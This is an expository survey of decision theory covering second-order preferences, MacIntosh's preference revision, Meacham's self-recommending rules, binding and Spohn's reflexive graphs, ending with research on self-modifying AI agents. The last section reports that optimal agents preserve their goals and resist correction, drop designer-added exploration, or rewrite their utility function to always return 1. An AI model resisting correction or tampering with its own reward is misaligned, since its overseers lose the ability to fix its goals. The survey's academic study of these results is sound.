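Suppose a smoker prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather be someone who preferred to abstain. Her two preferences are consistent because they compare different things. She might assign a value of 4 to smoking while she wants to smoke, 1 to abstaining while she wants to smoke, and 6 to abstaining without wanting to smoke. If she expects to want a cigarette tonight whatever she does, she smokes, because 4 is greater than 1. She would still give up as much as 2 units of value for a treatment that removed the desire, since it would let her move from 4 to 6.

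On this account, a second-order preference has no special authority over a first-order one. Both come from a single ranking, and the second-order preference affects what she does only when one of her options would change what she wants. The example also depends on her expecting to still want to smoke after an evening without cigarettes. If abstaining were strong evidence that she had stopped wanting to smoke, abstaining would score nearly 6, and she would not prefer smoking.

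Many people feel that the higher preference ought to win anyway. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes a related conflict in which a man asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. Bystanders usually side with the person who plans ahead, as they do with the person who sets the alarm clock over the one who will not get up. Schelling mostly agreed, but pointed out that he wrote only when he was awake, so the self who might prefer to stay in bed had nobody to represent it. Sympathy for self-restraint also has limits, as when the person refusing food is anorexic.

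In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen described how a morality can order different rankings of a person's possible acts from more to less moral. One ranking might reflect only her own welfare, another might include her sympathy for other people, and a third might match what she actually chooses. Sen had earlier applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In what he called the assurance game, each person likes mutual cooperation best but would rather defect than cooperate with a defector. If two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma both act *as if* they had these preferences, they can end up better off even by the preferences they really have. MacIntosh thinks they must really acquire the new preferences, because someone who wants outcomes in one order but wants to act as if she wanted them in another has incoherent preferences.

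### Wanting a preference because it pays

Suppose the billionaire from the toxin puzzle finds a woman who despises boxing and offers her $1,000,000 if she sincerely loves it by midnight. She would prefer to love boxing, but she thinks no better of it than before and would be dismayed if her son came to love it without being paid. Jeffrey's notation represents her and the smoker in the same way, since each prefers having a preference that she lacks. But the smoker wants to lose her taste for cigarettes because of what she thinks about smoking, while the other woman wants to love boxing only for the reward. People can also endorse a preference that they know would cost them money, as when someone wishes she cared more about distant strangers.

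The same distinction applies to decision theories. Kagan's dilemma showed that the benefits of reasoning by FDT are not evidence that FDT is correct.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that it is irrational to believe something for money because beliefs should follow the evidence, but that no similar standard forbids acquiring a basic desire because it is useful to have. If so, an agent could rationally adopt new desires because they are useful, even though she could not rationally adopt new beliefs about rationality for that reason.

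### Why a constrained maximizer would change back

MacIntosh's case for changing desires begins with an objection to constrained maximization, which *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out at length. Like Parfit's discussion of principle (C), the objection relies on the fact that being trustworthy can stop benefiting an agent once the other person has done his part. Gauthier judges dispositions by how well they serve the agent's desires, so after her partner has cooperated, the rational disposition for her is to defect. She should acquire that disposition and defect, and a partner who can foresee this will not cooperate.

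If she made the disposition irrevocable, she would cooperate, but only because she could not drop a disposition that, by Gauthier's own test, she should now drop. Asking which disposition is best "overall" does not help either, because after her partner has acted, the best one from then on is a disposition to defect.

Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapse in this way does not deliberate in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, agrees, but thinks the agent cannot deliberate that way while she keeps her old desires, because once her partner has acted, defecting is the way to get what she wants.

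Gauthier could refuse to apply the test a second time and say that the original decision to acquire the disposition settles the matter. MacIntosh sees no reason to count the earlier commitment but not the later one. Refusing would also return Gauthier to principle (A), under which Parfit's captive has to die over a coconut.

### Acquiring desires that the later act will satisfy

In MacIntosh's own theory, an act is rational if it best satisfies the desires that the agent has when she acts, provided that those desires are rational to have. A set of desires *P* passes this test if no other set *Q* that she could have would do more to bring about the things that *P* is a desire for:

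$$EU_P(\text{having } P) \;\ge\; EU_P(\text{having } Q) \quad \text{for every } Q$$

Both sides measure success by *P*. Most desires pass the test, because people who want something usually pursue it. The later proofs that a self-modifying agent will protect its utility function rely on a similar idea. A set of desires can fail the test when other people respond to what the agent wants.

One of MacIntosh's main examples is nuclear deterrence. A leader wants to minimize harm to everyone. Her enemy can read her character and will attack unless she would retaliate, but retaliating would only kill more people. Suppose, adapting MacIntosh's figures, that an attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation does 50 more. As she is now, she would not retaliate, so the attack is certain and the harm is 50. If she came to want to retaliate, the chance of an attack would fall to 1%, and the expected harm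 would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. Because she wants to minimize harm, she should become someone who wants to retaliate.

She has to want retaliation for its own sake. If she wanted it only to prevent harm, she would stop wanting it as soon as the enemy attacked, and the enemy would know this in advance. MacIntosh adds that the change should be as small as possible. She should go on hating harm in every other situation, and want to retaliate only against an attacker whom her readiness might have deterred, so she will not want to retaliate if she learns that the enemy was always going to attack. After any other attack she will want to retaliate, and she has no reason to change back, because she no longer has the desire that retaliation would frustrate.

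MacIntosh shows that acquiring the preferences of Sen's assurance game may not be enough to bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when people choose in secret. Suppose an agent with these preferences values mutual cooperation at 40, defecting against a cooperator at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating with a defector at 10. If her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. She has no more reason to cooperate than to defect, and the same is true of her partner if he shares her preferences. MacIntosh therefore proposes a desire to cooperate with anyone who has a matching desire, and a stronger desire to defect against people who always cooperate, always defect, or seem likely to defect this time. Two people with these desires cooperate because of what the other wants, so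 neither has to predict the other's choice first.

MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, applies the proposal to Newcomb's problem as well. On Monday, the agent who follows CDT can acquire a desire to leave the open box alone. Suppose that leaving it comes to be worth as much to her as $1,500. On Wednesday, if *p* is the chance that the closed box is full, her two options are worth:

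- one box: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,500
- both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT now recommends one-boxing, whatever *p* is. She used CDT to choose the new desire, and she uses it again to act on it.

MacIntosh believes that an ideally rational agent would not need a pill or a hypnotist to change her desires. They would change by themselves when she saw the advantage, much as beliefs change when people see new evidence. This is hard to accept, because the billionaire's offer gives the woman a reason to *want* to love boxing, and it is not clear how she gets from there to loving it. MacIntosh answers that in such situations a reason to want a preference is also a reason to have it, but anyone who thinks an agent can benefit from a preference without endorsing it is likely to deny this. The rest of his theory does not require desires to change by themselves, since he also allows her to take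 the pill and weigh its disadvantages.

### Judging by the old desires or the new

Kavka had considered similar changes in the 1970s, and thought the leader might be rational to arrange one but would be corrupting herself. If deterrence fails, she will kill millions of people for something she would previously have considered worthless. MacIntosh replies that her old desires are no longer the standard, because a rational act serves the desires the agent has when she acts. The old desires were also her reason for replacing them, and she will not regret the change.

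Her lack of regret proves little, since the new desires would prevent her from regretting even a foolish change. Having a good reason to give up a standard also does not prove that the standard was wrong about what she would do next. MacIntosh's reply works best on a Humean view, where an aim is rational only because the agent has it. Like Darwall's suggestion that people might come to prefer keeping their agreements, it does not help Parfit's Self-interest Theory.

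In his 2013 article, MacIntosh argues that theories with a fixed aim contradict themselves. Such a theory requires acts that promote its aim and forbids intending to act against that aim. Suppose the leader could have herself brainwashed into intending to retaliate. The brainwashing would promote the aim of reducing harm, so the theory requires it. But it would also give her a forbidden intention, so MacIntosh concludes that the theory forbids it too. This last step assumes that any act that would cause an irrational intention is also irrational. Parfit rejects that assumption. In his robbery case, drinking the drug was rational even though it made the owner act irrationally.

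Changing one's desires also raises the question of whether the satisfaction that counts is that of the old desires or the new ones. In the 1993 paper, MacIntosh imagines someone who wants as many marbles as possible and has none. A man will give her five if she comes to want exactly five. She can accept happily, since she will have more than she would otherwise get and will be content with them. In a second case, he will give her five only if she comes to hate marbles, and he will then force them on her. Judged by her present desire, five is still better than none, but once she has them she will wish she had none.

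MacIntosh compares three views of what she should aim at. The first is that she should bring about what she wants now, whether or not she will still want it when it happens, so she should accept. The second is that she should aim for the most satisfaction over her whole life, giving her future desires the same weight as her present ones, so she should refuse if she would hate the marbles enough. The third is that she should consider only the present desires she will still have when they are fulfilled, so she has no reason to accept.

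MacIntosh defends the first view by pointing out that people buy life insurance because they want their families to be secure after they die. They will have no desires left to satisfy by then, yet buying it seems rational. This is a good argument against the third view, and against any version of the second that ignores what happens after death. But it does not show that the agent may disregard the person who will have to live with the marbles, because that person, unlike the dead, will mind what happens. He adds that nobody can consistently choose by two conflicting rankings at once, such as a present preference for spending money on films and a later one for having saved it for a house. That is true, but the agent might still weigh one desire against the other, as people do with conflicting desires they have at the same time.

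One could also doubt that she will be the same person once her desires change, especially if the change is as great as learning to want nuclear retaliation. MacIntosh holds that a person survives such a change if her new desires developed rationally from her old ones, just as she survives changing her mind in response to evidence.

### A new theory or new desires

MacIntosh's agent takes one box on Wednesday, and so does an agent who still has her old desires but now reasons by FDT. Neither thinks she is acting irrationally, and neither would undo her change if she could do so before choosing. An agent who had only bound herself to take one box, and still reasoned by CDT with her old desires, would gladly undo the binding. An observer who sees only that the first two agents leave the $1,000 cannot tell which has a new theory and which has new desires.

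In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh considers beings that have rules instead of preferences, such as machines that follow a program, and suggests that where rules and preferences select the same behaviour, the difference may be only in name. Readers of his drafts had objected that his "preference" for cooperating was really a principle of choice. He answered that acts can be part of the outcomes people want, so someone can want to have cooperated. But if any act can count as something the agent wanted for its own sake, one can describe any behaviour as maximizing. Attributing such a desire to her is informative only if the desire also affects something else, such as what she would give up to satisfy it.

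Suppose the open box held $2,000 all along, and that the predictor knew this but the agent finds out only on Wednesday. The agent to whom leaving the open box is worth $1,500 will now take both boxes. The FDT agent expects $990,000 from one box and $12,000 from both, so she still takes one, and she would do so for any amount in the open box below $980,000. If the first agent had foreseen this on Monday, she could have given herself a stronger desire to leave the open box. She could make the same choice as the FDT agent in every case she foresaw, and she would still justify each choice by what it causes.

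## Decision rules asked to choose among decision rules, 1978 to 2012

Gauthier and MacIntosh wanted to know how people who pursue their own aims could keep promises. Other philosophers arrived at a similar question while arguing about CDT and EDT. In 1982, Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so a general enough theory should apply to it. In a passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the problem of which theory to adopt for that sequence the "world decision problem". A theory recommends itself in some worlds and a rival in others.

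Which decision rule an agent should adopt depends on the problems it expects to face as well as on its current theory. Under CDT, an agent who expects Newcomb's problem and can change before the prediction should become a one-boxer, but an agent who expects only Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon rewards two-boxers, should not.

### When a rule recommends itself

Meacham made Skyrms's idea precise. A decision problem consists of an agent's credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every possible decision problem. Meacham calls a particular set of credences and utilities a perspective. A rule is self-recommending from a perspective if the strategies that describe how its followers might behave are among those the rule ranks highest from that perspective.

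This definition compares patterns of behaviour. If EDT ranks another strategy above the one its followers use, it recommends different acts, but the ranking does not establish which theory explains why those acts are rational, because several theories might recommend them.

Meacham does not expect even a good rule to recommend itself from every perspective, and he sets aside three kinds of agent. One is an agent who expects her beliefs to go wrong. Suppose she knows that a coin landed heads but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. EDT will rank "always bet on heads" above the strategy of an EDT agent, because the EDT agent will choose with worse information. So Meacham considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, which means revising their credences in the standard way when they get new evidence and never losing evidence they already have.

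He also requires the agent to expect her utilities to stay the same. Someone who now cares about the happiness of all sentient beings, but expects to care only about money later, would prefer a strategy of promoting happiness throughout her life, but only because she disagrees with her future self about what is valuable. This requirement excludes MacIntosh's solution, in which the agent deliberately acquires new desires.

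Finally, the agent must be almost certain that she will not lapse. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes there. Under EDT, she should stay at home. But the strategy of going to the bar and not drinking has an even higher value, because the value of a strategy is the value of sticking to it.

If a rule fails to recommend itself to an agent who meets all three conditions, the cause cannot be bad memory, changing tastes or weakness of will.

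### How both theories fail

EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in a paper first published in 1978. To keep the story consistent, they excluded anyone whose disposition would make a correct prediction impossible, such as a person who would take both boxes if she saw the million and only one if she did not. EDT agents may play, but they usually leave with only $1,000.

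Meacham compares followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) with followers of "X-decision theory", who take only the first box whatever they see. Before the predictor acts, EDT ranks the X-followers' strategy far above that of its own followers, although it recommends taking both boxes once the agent can see what they contain.

The ordinary Newcomb's problem would work as an example for CDT if the predictor has yet to act. Meacham instead uses a case with no predictor, which Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) call Satan's Apple in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, though she keeps what she has taken.

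In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The offers come faster and faster, so that Satan has made all of them within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion costs her 10. Eve is also sure that her decision about one piece will not affect her decisions about the others. If the other pieces she takes are worth *s* in total, her first choice looks like this:

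| | She takes finitely many other pieces | She takes infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first piece | *s* + ½ | *s* + ½ − 10 |
| Refuse it | *s* | *s* − 10 |

Taking the piece is better by ½ in both columns, so CDT recommends taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. Eve takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or very nearly 1 by stopping after the hundredth. She can work this out before the first offer. CDT therefore ranks stopping after a hundred pieces far above what a CDT agent does.

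If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she would not have this problem, since taking everything would plainly be a bad option. When she chooses piece by piece, planning to stop after the millionth does not help, because under CDT she should take one more when she gets there.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires this Eve to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they hand her decisions to an infinite series of advisors, who sit in separate cubicles and each decide about one piece. Advisor 37 wants only what is best for Eve and knows he cannot influence the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37. If he thinks the others reason as he does, refusing would be good evidence that they will refuse too. EDT would count that evidence in favour of refusing, but Arntzenius and colleagues do not, because they are causal decision theorists.

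The case is also a problem for "money pump" arguments, which try to show that certain preferences are irrational because someone who has them would accept a series of trades that each seem good to her but together guarantee a loss. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, note that agents like Eve can be exploited in this way although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. They consider binding as a possible solution, and conclude that if such solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid.

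### Binding as an extra act and binding as willpower

If Eve can commit herself at the start, CDT allows her to commit to taking the first million pieces and no others. No number of pieces is best, since one more is always slightly better, so Meacham lets the theory approve any option that comes close enough to the upper limit. Her commitment must be extremely firm. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece would ruin her, because over infinitely many offers she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

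Meacham formalizes this ability by giving the agent, at every choice, one binding act for each comprehensive strategy in addition to her ordinary acts. If she chooses a binding act, she immediately gets the outcome that following its strategy would have produced. With these acts available, EDT and CDT are both self-recommending. The EDT agent binds herself to one-boxing before she sees the boxes, and Eve binds herself to some finite number of pieces. Each does as well, by her own theory's standards, as a follower of any other rule.

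An agent who binds herself in this way has not abandoned her old theory. She followed its recommendation to bind herself, and she never makes a later choice that it forbids.

But this works only because the binding act removes the later choice. Suppose instead that on Monday the agent in Newcomb's problem follows CDT and changes how she makes decisions, so that on Wednesday she considers both acts and chooses by FDT. She then seems to face a decision problem on Wednesday in Meacham's sense, with credences, utilities and two available acts, and she chooses the act that CDT forbids.

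Meacham contrasts binding acts with a second kind of binding, closer to willpower, which gives an agent no extra options but ensures that she carries out her plans. Meacham argues that this ability would not help a follower of CDT. If her plan contains only acts that CDT allows, she would have reached the same outcome without it. If she carries out a plan that includes an act CDT forbids, she was not a follower of CDT.

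On this view, someone who resolves on Monday to one-box and does so on Wednesday by sheer determination has departed from CDT, even if CDT reasoning led her to make the resolution. Meacham mentions that an iron will could instead be treated as a binding act, in which case she made her only choice on Monday, and it was the one CDT recommended. Both descriptions fit everything she does, but they differ over whether she still had a choice on Wednesday.

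The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of determination under the name of resolute choice. A resolute chooser makes a plan and fits her later choices to it, while a sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen observes that sophisticated choosers will sometimes pay someone else a modest fee to act for them, even though they would be better off acting for themselves and keeping the money, however things turned out. Critics reply that resolute choice is impossible. They argue that people can make resolutions but, when the time comes, will choose as if facing a new problem, so the plan without the fee was never open to them.

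According to the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen defends only plans that the agent can justify both when she makes them and when she acts on them. Saving the fee passes this test because she values the money at both times. It is harder to see how she could justify drinking Kavka's toxin once she has the million.

### Whether a theory is to blame when its followers cannot bind themselves

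Arntzenius and colleagues do not think Eve's fate counts against CDT. In their view, she suffers because she cannot bind herself, and that inability is not a failure of rationality. Meacham generalizes this view as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position.

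The Binding Principle would excuse both failures of self-recommendation. It would also affect the argument over why causal decision theorists, if they are so smart, are not rich. Gibbard and Harper had answered with the transparent-box case, in which EDT agents also end up poor. Arntzenius answered in 2008 with a case in which an agent bets on a series of ten baseball games. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win that bet.

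A CDT agent ignores the predictor because its predictions have no effect on the game. She backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead over ten games, with nine wins and one loss. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears. If she hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She expects to finish $7 behind, so before hearing a prediction she would choose to bind herself to backing the Yankees.

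Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT, because EDT agents lose money in them only if they cannot bind themselves. CDT agents who can bind themselves still lose out in Newcomb's problem when the predictor acted before they were born. So the principle, which three causal decision theorists used to defend standard decision theory, also rules out two of CDT's replies to EDT.

The ability to bind oneself does help a CDT agent with another puzzle. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. As soon as the man decides on one city, the other looks safer under CDT. In a variant that Reed Richter suggested, the man is in the desert halfway between the two and must choose a direction at every step. Each city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, in five hours.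 He turns back and forth for four hours before he has to head for the nearer city. He could have foreseen this, and if he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it with the suggestion that the man's trouble does not count against CDT because he could avoid it by tossing a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Such a coin would put the man in a different situation, since it would raise his chance of survival from almost none to 50%. Giving Eve the power to bind herself also changes her situation, and what CDT would recommend there does not make its original advice any better. Omniscience would be useful too, but that does not excuse a theory that gives bad advice to everyone who lacks it.

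Schwarz accepts the parallel but is less troubled by it. He has argued that ideally rational agents could randomize, and he has some sympathy for the view that they could also bind themselves. This might settle what ideal agents would do, but it leaves open what Eve and the man in the desert should do.

Meacham grants that a theory is not at fault if *no* rule could avoid a bad result without binding. So he describes a rule that can, and calls it cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act at the beginning. If *CS* is a comprehensive strategy, and *ic* and *iu* are her initial credences and utilities, the strategy's value is:

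$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_{i} ic(w_i : CS)\, iu(w_i)$$

As in Meacham's general formula, the colon marks where causal and evidential versions differ. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and does whatever it assigns to her present problem. She does not need willpower or an earlier plan. The rule now permits Eve to stop taking apple at some point, but does not require her to.

One might ask why an agent should be guided by credences she no longer has. Meacham answers that her current credences still matter, because they are part of the decision problem to which the strategy assigns an act. He also thinks *ic* should probably stand for the credences she ought to have with no evidence, since there is nothing special about the ones she happened to have first.

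Cohesive decision theory also has odd results. Under its evidential version, the agent should leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent-box case. The theory also implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, even though she will probably drink there. The advice to the alcoholic seems a serious fault, because it is good only for someone who can follow it through, and she has reason to think she can't.

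Eve might stop at the hundredth piece either because she follows CDT and has bound herself to stop, or because she follows cohesive decision theory. If Satan took away her power to bind herself, she would eat the whole apple under CDT but could still stop under cohesive decision theory. Binding herself therefore does not show that she has adopted a rival theory.

### Committing early and choosing differently later

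Some causal decision theorists think their theory needs no repair. In 2004, the philosopher Simon Burgess divided Newcomb's problem into two stages. Before the predictor has gathered its information, an agent should commit herself to taking only the closed box. Afterwards, her evidence supports taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Burgess as someone who accepts this kind of inconsistency over time as rational.

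If an agent who pays to bind herself on Monday could still reason by CDT on Wednesday, she would pay up to $1,000 to be free again. On both days she compares the effects of the acts open to her, so her willingness to pay for a commitment is no evidence that she has begun to doubt CDT.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) explains why a theory's best plan can differ from its best present act. An agent controls only what she is doing now, and should treat her future choices as if someone else would make them. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma can each choose their best available option and still get a result that both dislike, and the same can happen to one person choosing on two different days. This explains how CDT can be consistent, though Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a correct theory should not have to recommend its own replacement.

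### A causal decision theorist who one-boxes

Wolfgang Spohn favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades, but by 2012 he had come to find the usual defence, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that CDT recommends one-boxing after all, once the agent includes her own decision in her picture of what causes what. If he is right, she doesn't need a new theory to one-box.

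The usual picture has three parts:

$$\text{prediction} \rightarrow \text{money} \leftarrow \text{act}$$

Nothing connects the act to the prediction, so taking both boxes is better. But an act has causes too, and the most immediate is what Spohn calls the agent's decision situation, the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in her intention. He adds it to the picture, which he then calls a reflexive decision graph, and supposes that the predictor is responding to it:

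$$\text{prediction} \leftarrow \text{decision situation} \rightarrow \text{act}$$

The decision situation is now a common cause of the prediction and the act. An agent who decides to one-box causes both the predictor to expect this and herself to do it, so CDT recommends deciding to one-box. Removing the decision situation from the graph leaves an arrow from the act back to the prediction. Spohn explains that this arrow is a remnant of the common cause and does not represent backward causation.

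Ellery Eells had already included the decision situation in such a graph in 1982 and still recommended two-boxing. In his version, some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. Since she knows her decision situation, her act gives her no further evidence about that factor, so she has no reason to give up the extra $1,000. Spohn's conclusion, by contrast, depends on the predictor responding to the decision itself.

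Spohn makes the same distinction about smoking. He accepts the usual causal answer to the smoking lesion problem, which is to smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke. Spohn's agent therefore agrees with FDT about both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, although she considers only ordinary causes.

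Spohn thinks that his argument works best for the toxin puzzle, where a billionaire pays for a decision, made before midnight, to drink a toxin the next day. He counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided, so someone who has decided to drink the toxin drinks it the next day without deliberating again. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, agrees with Kavka about the toxin puzzle and thinks that in Newcomb's problem, too, reasons to intend an act differ from reasons to do it.

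Much depends on whether the woman can reconsider. Spohn's graphs allow only one decision for each act, and he says that an agent who expects to decide again has not really decided. That may be a fair account of being decided, but it does not show that the woman can become decided when she knows that drinking will do her no good. If she reconsiders the next day, she faces a new decision situation that the scanner never examined, and she has no reason to drink.

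Newcomb's problem adds a difficulty, because the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. The belief about polar bears follows easily from other things people know, but a commitment to one-boxing would have to come from her being rational, and the argument was supposed to establish whether rational people one-box.

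Schwarz interprets Spohn as recommending that everyone bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, in case they ever meet the problem. On that reading, Newcomb's Revenge is an objection, because it would cost such people a million dollars. Spohn also leaves open what rule an agent should follow when she must make several decisions over time, and says he thinks nobody knows. His treatment of the two puzzles does not require an answer, because each contains only one decision and one act. Eve would need an answer, because she has infinitely many decisions to make.

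## Why a self-modifying agent keeps its goals, 2003 to 2026

Philosophers who discussed binding had to imagine something that could change how a person chooses, such as a pill or a hypnotist, but a computer program could rewrite its own code. Since 2003, computer scientists have tried to prove what such a program would do, and they have usually concluded that it would keep its goals. The proofs depend on an assumption that Newcomb's problem violates, so they do not show that the program would keep its decision theory.

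### Judging a new goal by the old one

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself. The program starts with an ordinary method of acting and a separate routine that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the program's utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would bring more utility than leaving the code alone, the program makes the rewrite.

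A machine that leaves its code alone keeps looking for better rewrites. A proof that it should switch now therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. The proof must account for everything the rewritten machine would do, including its later rewrites.

A Gödel machine may replace even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the current one. A machine whose goal is to win at chess would usually win less often if it pursued a different goal, so it would rarely find such a proof. It could still change drastically in other ways. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the most rewarding behavior is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would keep its goal but lose almost all of its former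 decision procedure.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave an example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, its future self would work against what it now wants, so it has good reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which he considered odd cases. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for having a particular utility function stored in its memory. Second, the function might take up so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting the parts it never expects to use. Third, in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, and show this to an opponent, who then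 leaves it alone, as MacIntosh's nuclear leader did. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. In the cases of revenge, payment and surrender, changing its goals benefits the agent because someone else responds to those goals as well as to its actions.

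### What an agent expects of its later self

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees how a change will affect its behaviour, and that it judges the results by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens if either assumption fails. In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. Every action has two parts:

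$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; p_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world, and $p_{t+1}$ names the policy that will choose its next action. The agent leaves itself unchanged by naming the policy it already has. The names could be computer programs. Some policies must be unnamed, because there are always more policies than actions. In another version of the model, the agent names its next utility function instead.

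Their example is a chess program that earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each move. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that the program values each move 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a steady reward of *r* per move is worth 10*r* in total. Suppose also that it averages 0.6 per move while it tries to win and would average 0.1 if it stopped caring. The model includes three kinds of agent, which would value the command as follows:

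| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that always switching to the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for this agent. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves however it modifies itself, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't type the command because it predicts that its future self would play badly.

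For realistic agents, they proved that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later changes into will act just as well by the original utility function. If *h* is the history so far and $Q_1$ is the value of an action according to the agent's original goals, then at every step *t*:

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

The proof works forward one step at a time. Naming a policy that would choose worse than the original after some possible observation would make the agent's present action less valuable than if it had kept the original, so an optimal agent will not do it. It may still make harmless changes, such as one that lets it compute faster, or adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations it will never reach. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers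 every policy that is optimal for a realistic agent.

Such an agent keeps its goals even when its designers got them wrong, and it will resist correction. It can still change how it chooses actions while keeping those goals. For example, if its designers want it to try unfamiliar actions occasionally so that it learns more, it may remove this habit, since exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

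### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether a nearly perfect agent would be nearly as safe. They considered an agent whose first choice costs it at most ε in expected utility, compared with the best choice available. The agent values each step γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, so a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. It can therefore choose a successor that will eventually behave very badly and still be within ε of the best choice. Measured at step *t*, the expected loss can be as large as

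$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With γ = 0.9, the most any agent can obtain or lose is 10. If ε is 0.1, the bound is about 0.29 at the eleventh step and reaches the full 10 at the forty-fifth.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents deteriorate so fast. Judged from the first step, the agent has lost no more than 0.1. If the discounting reflects what its designers care about, they have little reason to object. But if they added discounting only to make the calculations manageable, they will care a great deal about what happens at step forty-five.

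An agent that optimizes perfectly with slightly wrong information is safer. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. If its beliefs are wrong by at most ε, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

or about 1.65 with the same numbers. Neither bound grows with time, and the ability to self-modify does not make either of them worse. The agent will not make a change that looks harmful by its own nearly correct standards.

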